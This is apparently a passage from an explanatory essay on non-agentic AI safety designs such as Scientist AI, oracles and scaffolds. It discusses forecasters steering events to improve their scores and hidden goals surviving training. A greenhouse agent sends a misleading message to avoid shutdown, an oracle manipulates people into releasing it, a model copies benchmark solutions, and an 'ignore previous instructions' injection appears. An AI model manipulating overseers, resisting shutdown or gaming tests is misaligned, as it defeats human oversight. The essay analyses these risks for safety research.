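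The paper's own example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to a number of users who were healthy at first. Suppose the guardrail has to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before this happens, which makes 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

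Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the result could be completely different, because a network's errors often have a common cause. If a Predictor had wrongly learned that agreeing with a delusion calms people down, it might approve all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If one Predictor in 100 had learned this, 1% of Predictors would be dangerous. If the harm required three independent misconceptions, each equally common, the fraction would be one in a million.

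The important number is therefore how many independent errors a catastrophe requires, and an appendix to the paper makes the same point more technically. For the chatbot, that number could well be small, because flattery in today's models looks more like one broad tendency than thousands of separate errors.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misconception would conflict with other things the Predictor has to get right, such as paraphrases and logical consequences of the same statement, so training would penalise it. This works only if training includes enough questions about harm. If one training question in a million concerned harm, a Predictor could get all of those wrong and hardly raise its average loss. They therefore require a minimum share of such questions. LawZero said when it announced the paper that there was no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but a Predictor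 that is accurate on average could still fail on the few questions that matter most for safety.

Penalties also can't help if the misconception comes from the data. The theorem defines danger by the posterior's own estimates, so if the posterior has the same misconception, the Predictor wouldn't count as dangerous however many users it harmed.

### Assumptions that still need support

Nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell in practice. Nearly all randomly initialised networks predict badly, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where training is supposed to end. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. For C_bad, they suggest checking whether anything that guides training, such as the gradients used to adjust the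 network, also predicts which Predictors are dangerous.

The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't use C_bad, for readers who don't accept that C_bad is small. With unlimited computation, the Predictor would match the posterior, and the system would then be safe if the posterior was safe with the guardrail in place. No real training run reaches this limit.

Even that result requires the honest posterior to be safe, and checking answers one at a time does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, the guardrail released an answer that raised the chance of H from 0.1% to 0.12%. If ten such answers each multiplied the odds by 1.2, the chance would rise to about 0.62%, even though every answer had passed. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget, with each release using part of it. They leave the details to future work, including how the effects of separate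 answers combine. The data might also contain too little information about a hazard for even a perfect posterior to reveal it, which they treat as a separate question.

Contextualization is also unfinished, since the paper lists what it must achieve but gives no complete algorithm. The task is enormous because software would have to process roughly the same text that companies use to train language models and decide what each passage asserts and who asserted it. When in doubt, the software should take the cautious default and record a communication act. Bengio and colleagues accept that some errors would remain, and want the system to express more uncertainty or decline to answer where the data look suspicious.

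Scientist AI's designers also don't want to start from an existing language model, which may already have absorbed human goals. But they think experiments on a converted language model could provide some early evidence about the method.

Hidden knowledge is perhaps the hardest problem. A network might register internally that a message contains a coded threat and still output a low risk estimate. Getting a model to reveal what it knows is called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem with the Explainer, which produces intermediate statements in plain language. The Predictor must assign each one a probability, and those probabilities determine the final answer. A false explanation would have to stay consistent with all the Predictor's other estimates, or its loss would rise.

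This can't reach knowledge that the network can't put into words. A hidden goal might survive in that knowledge, alongside a set of respectable explanations. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a goal could do serious harm only by producing many coordinated errors, which the theorem covers. But this answer is only as good as the case for the terms C_bad and R_shell.

### Outside criticism and LawZero's plans

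*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the 2025 proposal rather than the later theorem. It objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail could withhold such a plan, but only if the Predictor detected the danger.

The post's other main objection is that nobody can learn cause and effect from data without either acting on the world or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. The author answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

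The 2026 design assumes that causes come first, and its data would include the results of experiments. A randomised drug trial is evidence about causes no matter who ran it, so the objection doesn't show that Scientist AI couldn't learn causal facts. It is a stronger reason to doubt how useful the system would be at the frontier of research, where somebody has to choose and run the next experiment. Bengio and colleagues assign that job to people or to the scaffold. According to the post, such a system would probably lag behind AI that explores for itself.

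The 2026 paper contains no experiments. Related work from LawZero tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked part of a model's internal activity during one sentence, or added random noise to it, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Because some developers use masking during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could notice that it was in training. If so, a model with a hidden goal could behave well until training ended. That risk is a reason to want a Predictor that never acquires such a goal, but it isn't evidence that the proposed training would produce such a Predictor.

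In 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented Scientist AI as a foundation for safe superintelligence. LawZero's first planned product is less ambitious. According to *How to keep AI in check*, an admiring Be Giant article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that monitors other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

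### What the safety case leaves out

Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantee to hidden goals that arise within a single Predictor, so it covers neither human misuse nor agents that people build on the Predictor. They also exclude three other sources of harm:

- Honest mistakes: the Predictor may misjudge a danger because it had too little data or computation.
- Adversarial queries: someone may write a query that tricks the system. Contextualization should help a little, because "ignore previous instructions" on a web page becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. It would not stop an attack on the contextualization software itself.
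- Several interacting Predictors: the proof covers only one, and Bengio and colleagues don't know whether its guarantee would hold for a group.

LawZero's planned guardrail would be part of a system that contains an agent, and a capable agent might search for harmful actions that the guardrail rates as safe. Bengio said in his 2025 talk that developers would have to design the agents not to exploit the guardrail this way, and that he had plans for doing so.

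## How predictions and answers can still steer the world

Even if training produces a Predictor with no hidden goals, as Bengio and colleagues hope, people would still read its answers and act on them, and their actions could change the events it predicted. An oracle with a goal, even one as harmless-sounding as a high accuracy score, could deliberately use its answers to influence events.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

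Suppose a widely trusted AI system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the published figure is 50% or lower, depositors stay calm and the real chance of failure is 5%. If the figure is above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 95%.

Because depositors react to the published forecast, a 5% forecast of the bank's failure and a 95% forecast would both be accurate. Instructing the system to be accurate therefore doesn't determine which one it publishes, although the bank will probably survive the first and fail after the second. Depositors might run even if they understand that the forecast is causing the run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about a forecast of falling share prices. Investors who believe the forecast are better off selling, even if they would all prefer the price to rise.

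A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. An economy can recover from that, but a forecast of war could work the same way if two nuclear powers both trusted it and mobilised in response.

Researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2020. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), it happens whenever a model makes predictions about people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which developers fit a model to the world, and releasing the model then changes that world.

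The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem invalidated economic forecasts altogether. But as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, later scholars showed that an accurate forecast must exist if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, with no sudden jumps. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point because it equals the probability it brings about.

If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no fixed point. If the government would rescue the bank when the forecast chance of collapse was above 50%, and would otherwise let it collapse, every forecast would be wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which prevents the cases.

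*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask an oracle about future dangers, we want its predictions to defeat themselves, so that we act on the warning and the prediction turns out wrong. Conversely, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives algorithms that can always find well-calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions shape the outcome, but those predictions aren't always desirable.

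### Why a better score doesn't settle it

Developers usually train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for reporting the true probability. The logarithmic penalty usually used to train classifiers and language models is one such rule. Proper scoring rules work well if the forecast can't affect the outcome.

In the bank example, both accurate forecasts have an average score of about −0.20, so the rule favors neither. If the numbers were slightly different, with a calm bank having a 10% chance of failing and a panicked one a 99% chance, the accurate forecasts would score about −0.33 and −0.06. A system that used its own influence to get the best score would publish 99% and cause the run, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a likely survival.

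The forecast with the best score, meaning the lowest average squared error, might not be accurate. Suppose that a company's chance of default is 15% plus half of whatever chance the forecaster publishes. The only accurate forecast is 30%, and its average squared error is 0.21. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the real chance falls to 15% and the average squared error falls to 0.15.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one for which only the true probability normally gets the top score, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the probabilities that result from making it. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, where the two match, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In simulations of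 948 random toy worlds with five possible outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, which is a large error for a system valued for its accuracy.

For yes-or-no questions, developers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already constructed a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in such cases. But to make the error arbitrarily small, Oesterheld and colleagues need rules that penalize mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than mistakes at others, so a system trained on them might predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. And if there are several fixed points, even the rules for yes-or-no questions favour either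 the highest or the lowest, which again gives the system a preference about the outcome.

Boeken and colleagues instead change what the system predicts. It could publish the chance that the bank fails if depositors withdraw less than a tenth of their money, and the chance that it fails if they withdraw more than half. These figures stay true whatever people do after reading them, as long as the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals and no hidden factor drives both withdrawals and failure. However, a depositor still has to guess what the other depositors will do.

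Ordinary scoring rules can fail even here, because the forecaster is scored only on the case that occurs, and the forecast may influence which case that is. Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions, one of which applies to decisions and aligns the forecaster's score with the decision-maker's interests. This works in theory, but it gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, which non-agentic designs are supposed to avoid.

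The other solution penalises only the estimated gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then score equally well, so the system would have no reason to favour the more predictable outcome, but also no reason to save the bank. Estimating the gap for a yes-or-no event also requires more than one outcome under the same conditions, but a particular bank fails only once.

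### Letting the scaffold choose

Another approach is to train the system as if its forecasts had no influence, and to retrain it whenever the world changes. Perdomo and colleagues studied this repeated retraining, and Oesterheld and colleagues showed that it can lead to fixed points without making the system prefer one over another.

But something still has to determine which fixed point the predictor reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose chance of failure rises gradually with the chance forecast in a newspaper, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper starts at 50% and keeps replacing its forecast with the chance of failure that the last one produced, the forecast falls to 10%. If it starts at 70%, it rises to 90%. An arbitrary starting point therefore determines how likely the bank is to fail, even though nobody has steered it towards failure.

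Scientist AI would make this choice openly. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to treat publication as an event that someone could bring about, and to estimate what would follow from each possible figure. (Developers could teach it this with small staged experiments in which a forecast affects its own outcome.) The scaffold then looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(bank fails | context, and the system publishes q)

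where Q is the Predictor's estimate. In the first bank example, the scaffold would find 5% and 95% and choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. If no figure fits, it can publish the one that comes closest, or nothing.

This removes the risk that a goal hidden in the Predictor makes the choice, provided that training is consequence-invariant. The system as a whole still steers the bank, but now by a written rule. Publishing 5% seems obviously right for a sound bank, but the choice is much harder for an insolvent one that should close before it takes more deposits. Withholding a figure can also steer the bank, because depositors may take a missing figure as a warning if the system publishes one for every other bank.

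### Rewards for long-run accuracy

The incentive to steer gets stronger if training rewards accuracy over many forecasts. Suppose a system forecasts every week whether ships will get through a dangerous strait. The situation is so unstable that the best it can do is forecast a 50% chance, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Suppose also that one falsely confident warning would scare shipping companies away for good.

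The false warning adds at most 0.75 to this week's error and saves 0.25 in every later week, because an empty strait is perfectly predictable. The savings offset the added error within three weeks, and the net saving over a year is about 12 points. A system rewarded for a low yearly total would therefore have reason to issue the warning. Taken much further, the same reasoning favours a simple, static world, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

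Developers can score each forecast separately, which removes the reason to make one less accurate so that later ones score better. But the bank with a 99% chance of failure shows that a model can also improve its score on a single forecast by steering. Training on historical data doesn't determine whether a model will learn to do this, as Hubinger and colleagues explain, because the model's own predictions never influenced that data. Such training neither rewards nor punishes a model for taking its own influence into account.

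Armstrong and O'Rorke designed two oracles to be safe even if the system is extremely intelligent and tries to maximise its reward. They assume the worst, namely that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
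2. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer permanently. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real profit figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer.

If E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

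R = E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, F is the real profit and o is the oracle's answer. The oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads what it wrote, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the profit it would expect in a world where the answer stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same conclusion from a diagram of causes, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

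For the bank, the oracle would report the chance of failure if no forecast were announced. If that was 5%, people would read 5% and stay calm. But a forecast that ignores its own effect can be quite inaccurate once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company might earn 6. If people did see it, the company earned 70% of that plus 60% of the forecast. A public forecast of 6 therefore produced a profit of 7.8, and the accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that nobody saw, but not on public ones.

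For warnings, this is often an advantage. A health ministry wants to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing, and a counterfactual oracle would come close to telling it. The design has other costs, though:

- It learns only from erasures. If 1% of answers are hidden, the oracle needs about 100 questions for each piece of feedback.
- Someone has to find out the truth after an erasure. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors would then actually test it.
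- People have to manage without a hidden answer. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first might predict the effects of the second one's answer, and the protection would fail.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's internal model of the world, so people needn't discard real answers. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that hiding the output is enough, because even if people ignore one oracle, other AI systems might predict what it would have said and act on that. They would rather ask the model about a world that contains no powerful AI.

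The low-bandwidth oracle of Armstrong and O'Rorke limits what an answer can contain:

1. People write a list of permitted answers, each of which they consider safe. In the simplest case, the list is "yes" and "no".
2. The oracle picks one.
3. People act on the answer and see what happens.
4. They reward the oracle and end the episode before asking anything else.

If the oracle is given a list of ten shares and asked which will perform best this week, it might get a reward of 1 for picking the best, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced rewards in between. It can only pick from the list, so it cannot write a persuasive speech or malicious code.

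The list also rules out most of what makes an intelligent oracle useful, such as explanations and new designs. Splitting a long answer among several oracles can reintroduce the danger. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. Unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message.

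A short answer can be as self-fulfilling as a long one. In the bank example, "below 50%" or "above 50%" is enough to determine whether the bank survives. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend the low-bandwidth oracle mainly for questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it.

Both designs also rely on the oracle pursuing only the reward its designers defined. If training left it with another goal, such as staying in service, it could still have a reason to manipulate an answer that earns no reward.

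### Predicting someone dangerous

A model can also cause harm by accurately predicting a harmful agent. If someone asks a goalless model to continue a fraudster's email, it will write a fraudulent email. Hubinger and colleagues are most worried about models that predict the output of dangerous AI systems, perhaps without the models' users knowing.

A language model can be viewed as a predictor of what would appear in its training data. On this view, a prompt is evidence about the world that produced the text. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players if it was played in 1990, but from a computer if it was played in 2022. Similarly, the more impressive the work a prompt calls for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI author.

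Suppose someone prompts a model with the title page of a complete solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Using invented numbers, suppose the model assigns a 1-in-10,000 chance to human researchers publishing a solution this year and a 1-in-1,000 chance to a deceptive superintelligent AI already existing. Such an AI would have a 50% chance of publishing a convincing fake. Given that the document exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0001), or about 83%. For an ordinary good paper that researchers are sure to write, that probability would be about 0.05%.

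The model might then write its best guess at a text designed to manipulate the reader, without wanting to manipulate anyone. It needn't be superintelligent for this to be harmful, since a person doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence would also be a bad source of advice. The evidence for this is slight and old. When GPT-3.5 continued an article about the future of AI, it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues caution that the model's extra training may have made it more likely to say so.

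Their remedies mostly try to make a human author more likely:

- Describe a world with less AI, for instance one in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. This helps only up to a point, because a superintelligent AI that already existed could have faked the evidence of the disaster.
- Remove AI-written text from the training data. Some would probably slip through, and an AI could also get people to write what it wanted.
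- Split the research into small, plausible pieces. If each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of coming from a malign AI, people should expect to meet one after about 1,000 pieces.
- Ask only for work that people could plausibly have done.

The last of these is the most dependable, but using it means giving up the superhuman answers that make a powerful oracle attractive. Hubinger and colleagues accept that careful prompting can't safely produce work that no conceivable human society could produce.

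Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic about models that imitate people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, so an advanced imitator should be unlikely to do so.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, and the part that decides might pursue accuracy as a goal and take over the world to get more computing power. They reply that this part would have learned from experience that its choices affect only the current computation. A theory in which those choices also affect the outside world would be more complicated and explain that experience no better,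 so the system would be unlikely to adopt it. Their reply assumes that the goal ends with the current prediction, which is another reason not to reward long-run accuracy.

Another argument, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert a well-timed "mistake" to gain influence here. Christiano considers this possible rather than likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that this hypothesis is more complex than one that describes only the world, because it has to describe both the beings and the world they are copying.

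Cohen and Hutter's argument applies when the model is imitating a human, and the chess example is about requests for which a human is no longer the most likely author, so the argument doesn't really contradict Hubinger and colleagues. Imitating humans could still be harmful, since people commit fraud and start wars. Scientist AI's Predictor should be less exposed to this problem because it estimates whether a statement is true instead of writing as a particular author would. The problem could come back if a scaffold used the Predictor to predict, word by word, what a brilliant researcher would write next.

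A safe imitator also doesn't guarantee a safe agent. Developers often train a language model to seek rewards while penalising it for straying too far from a purely predictive version of itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty is unreliable when the predictive version is a Bayesian model of a trusted person or policy. Such a model has to remain uncertain about what the trusted person would do in unfamiliar situations. If it gives a harmful action a 1-in-1,000 chance, the agent's penalty for taking that action is only ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

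### Plans that nobody can check

Karnofsky relied on people to judge a tool's plans before carrying them out. Yudkowsky replied in June 2012, in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*, that a driver can judge a route from Google Maps fairly easily, but a plan from a far more intelligent system might be too complex for anyone to evaluate. Displaying the plan's consequences doesn't solve this, because there are far too many to list. The program would have to pick out the ones that matter to people, which would require knowing a great deal about what people value.

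Suppose a tool proposes a gene therapy that cures malaria but makes the patients' grandchildren infertile. Its summary correctly gives the cost, the cure rate and the common side effects, but it omits the infertility because nobody thought to ask about grandchildren and the tool had no instruction to mention them. The tool hasn't lied or tried to harm anyone, but an entire population could take the treatment before anyone discovered the problem.

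Karnofsky's position is stronger than this example suggests. Readers can ask follow-up questions, compare alternatives and turn down any plan they don't understand. A tool with no stake in the outcome has no reason to hide the infertility if someone asks about it. People already rely on plans they can't check themselves when they cross a bridge, because engineers have a record of building bridges that stay up. A tool could earn trust similarly, starting with small plans whose results people can see.

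The disagreement depends largely on how much easier it is to check a plan than to produce one. Checking is sometimes vastly easier. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Hubinger and colleagues consider limiting a model to mathematical proofs that software can verify, but they point out that we know how to verify almost nothing else we want from a powerful AI. A clinical trial could test the malaria therapy, but it would have to run for two generations to reveal the harm.

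Using a second prediction to check the plan doesn't necessarily help. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a model predicts what a security camera in a diamond vault will show. The picture looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. Suppose people search 10,000 security plans for those whose predicted footage looks perfect. If 10 of the plans protect the diamond and 30 only fool the camera, a plan chosen at random from those 40 will fail to protect the diamond three times out of four. The search itself selects plans that fool the camera, so this can happen even if the model has no goals.

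Scientist AI is meant to answer the better question of whether the diamond is still there. That would help a lot if the assumptions behind the Predictor hold. Readers could also check the Explainer's intermediate statements, but a plan with 100,000 steps would still be too long for anyone to check.

Karnofsky has the stronger case on motive. If a system has no goals, a plan that nobody can understand is much less likely to be a trap than the same plan from an agent. But Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on the plan being a trap, and someone still has to decide whether to carry out a plan they don't understand.

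## How users can turn a question-answering system into an agent

Whoever decides whether to carry out a system's plans can hand that decision to a program. A short program that queries a good predictor and acts on the answers is an agent, even if the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, described this conversion in 2025. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have a program carry out the answers. Feeding new observations back in could give the system situational awareness. They warned that users might turn the system into an agent inadvertently.

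### From predictor to agent

Take a program that looks after tomato seedlings in a greenhouse. Its goal, G, is that at least 90% of them are alive in six weeks. Every hour, the program goes through four steps:

1. It lists ten possible actions, such as opening a vent or turning on the heater.
2. For each action, it asks the Predictor how likely G is if the program takes that action now.
3. It takes the action with the highest probability.
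4. It adds the action and the latest sensor readings to a log, then starts again.

In symbols, the program chooses

aₜ = argmax Q(G | hₜ, do(a))

where hₜ is the log at hour t, and argmax picks the action a on the list that gives the highest value. The notation do(a) means that the program itself brings the action about. This matters because gardeners mostly turn on heaters during frosts, when seedlings often die, so past records may associate heaters with dead seedlings. The program needs to know what the heater would do to the seedlings, not what heater use usually indicates about the weather.

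Six weeks is about 1,000 hours, so at ten queries an hour the program makes about 10,000 queries. A guardrail that checks every candidate action adds eleven queries an hour, ten for the chance of harm after each action and one for the chance of harm if the program does nothing. That makes 21 an hour, or about 21,000 in total. Comparing every possible sequence of three actions would take 10³ = 1,000 queries an hour, or about a million in total. The program can often avoid this, because a good Predictor's estimate for one action would already account for what the program is likely to do next.

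The user supplies the goal, the vents and heater supply the means to act, and the Predictor does most of the planning. The log provides situational awareness and serves as the memory that the Predictor lacks by design. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) defines an agent by this kind of closed loop between a goal and an environment, which a single model call doesn't have.

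A thermostat also runs a loop, but it can only control temperature. The greenhouse program could manage a shop if someone rewrote G and replaced the list of actions, because the Predictor can estimate the chance of almost anything.

### How instrumental subgoals return

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager will switch the program off to save money. The seedlings have a 90% chance of reaching the target if the program keeps running and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of G is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%.

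Opening a vent would raise the first figure from 90% to 92%, and the overall probability to about 79%. The program could instead send the manager a message that exaggerates the losses from switching off. If that cut the chance of a switch-off to 5%, the probability of G would be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 88%, so the program sends the message.

The Predictor gives honest estimates and has no preference among the outcomes. The self-preservation comes from step 3, which selects actions that make G more likely. That step would also favour actions that stop people from rewriting G. The instrumental convergence argument still applies, although the goal is now in a text file instead of the network.

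The risk depends on which actions the program can choose from. If the list contains only vent and heater settings, the program can't send a misleading message. The risk appears when another language model writes the list and the program has an email account. Those changes also make the program useful for tasks other than growing tomatoes.

A badly worded goal can cause trouble even without a threat of being switched off. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a set of programming tasks that developers use to compare AI agents. In one earlier run, a frontier model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site that hosted the solutions, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. A loop around the Predictor could also copy solutions if its goal were "the tests pass", since copying a known solution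 is a very reliable way to pass.

### What stays better than in a trained agent

A user-built agent is still easier to supervise than one that learned its goals through trial and error. Its goal is a sentence that anyone with access can read. If the sentence is wrong, they can change it without retraining the network, which might not produce the intended goal.

The loop is also easy to inspect. An auditor could see that the misleading message scored 88% and the vent 79%. To find out why the program chose the message, the auditor could ask the Predictor how likely a switch-off was in each case. A trained agent might also give a reason, but its real reason could be encoded in its parameters, where it would be harder to find.

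The largest advantage is that the Predictor has no reason to hide the risks. The program could ask it how likely each action is to mislead the manager, and reject any action above a set limit. A trained agent that wanted to keep running would have a reason to understate that likelihood. Bengio and colleagues give loss of human oversight as an example of a harm a guardrail could watch for, including cases where a system persuades its operators to disable monitoring.

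But a loop is much more likely to act on the Predictor's mistakes than a person who asks it occasional questions. Suppose each hour's list includes one harmful action that would score best if it passed the guardrail, and the guardrail wrongly passes such actions one time in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 hours is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Using the same Predictor to score success and harm can make this worse, since one misconception might make an action look both effective and safe.

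Bengio and colleagues want any agency to be in explicit, audited code. They would let the scaffold search databases or run calculations if this made the current answer more accurate. If a learned component chooses those searches, it should be judged by how well they improve predictions, not by their effect on the world. The greenhouse program is designed to affect the world, so it breaks this rule.

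### How much a scaffold adds

The language-model agents of 2023 were early versions of the same idea. AutoGPT, an open-source program, gave a model a written goal and let it plan and carry out one step after another. ReAct, a simple scaffold from the same period, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and researchers still use it as a baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found some additions of this kind improved performance as much as using 10 to 100 times more computation in initial training would have.

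More recent measurements of what scaffolds add disagree a lot. Some find large effects:

- On the original SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).
- Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried three scaffolds with five models on questions that require web searches and reading files. The choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most on the harder questions.
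- Gundlach and colleagues compared 18 models and found that a specialised scaffold could sometimes reach the same accuracy as a general one for about a hundredth of the cost.

Starace's 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

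Other studies find that scaffolds hardly matter. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared two companies' specialised scaffolds with its own general ones. METR resampled the results to check for chance. Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, no better than a coin toss, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

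*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%, though the study compared only two scaffolds. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, the scaffold had a modest effect on quality but a large one on running time. Dan and colleagues likewise found that the scaffold affected the cost of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, more than their accuracy.

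These results can be reconciled. Two sensible loops often perform about equally well, but a loop poorly suited to the task can make a model perform well below its ability. Nearly all the studies also compare one loop with another, whereas turning an oracle into an agent means going from no loop to a simple one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

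The success of very simple scaffolds is probably the most important finding for judging user-built agents, because it means a user with a capable model doesn't need an elaborate program to make an agent out of it. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the repaired tasks using mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, while GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% using Codex. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 88.2% and GPT-6 Astra 90.2%.

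### Whether a system needs training to act

This would be less relevant to Scientist AI if the ability to act came mainly from training. Today's leading models have been trained extensively to use tools and complete long tasks, so a simple loop around one of them contains a trained agent, whereas the Predictor would have no such training.

Agent training can make a large difference. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three agents that different teams built from the same 32-billion-parameter model. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks, training raised their scores from 14.3% to 40.2%, from 6.4% to 38.0%, and from 7.0% to 20.6%. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports a score of 36.6%, a 30% improvement over its base model.

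Changing a single part of the scaffold improves scores much less than training does. In an experiment on the same tasks, described in *Harness Engineering* (2026), better tools added 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory added 5.6, while a new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. This comparison makes training look somewhat more effective than it is, because the small models that were trained started from such low scores and learned partly from stronger models.

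A system may also become a strong agent without being trained as one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on programming problems without an agent loop also improved the model's results inside one. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) cites an earlier system, Agentless, that was competitive with full agents even though it followed a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, repairing it, and checking the repair.

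Ríos-García and colleagues found that scientific agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. A scaffold can't easily fix these weaknesses, but a good Predictor should not have them, because its training is meant to teach it to update on evidence. Its data would also include records of past tool use, from which it could learn what tools tend to do.

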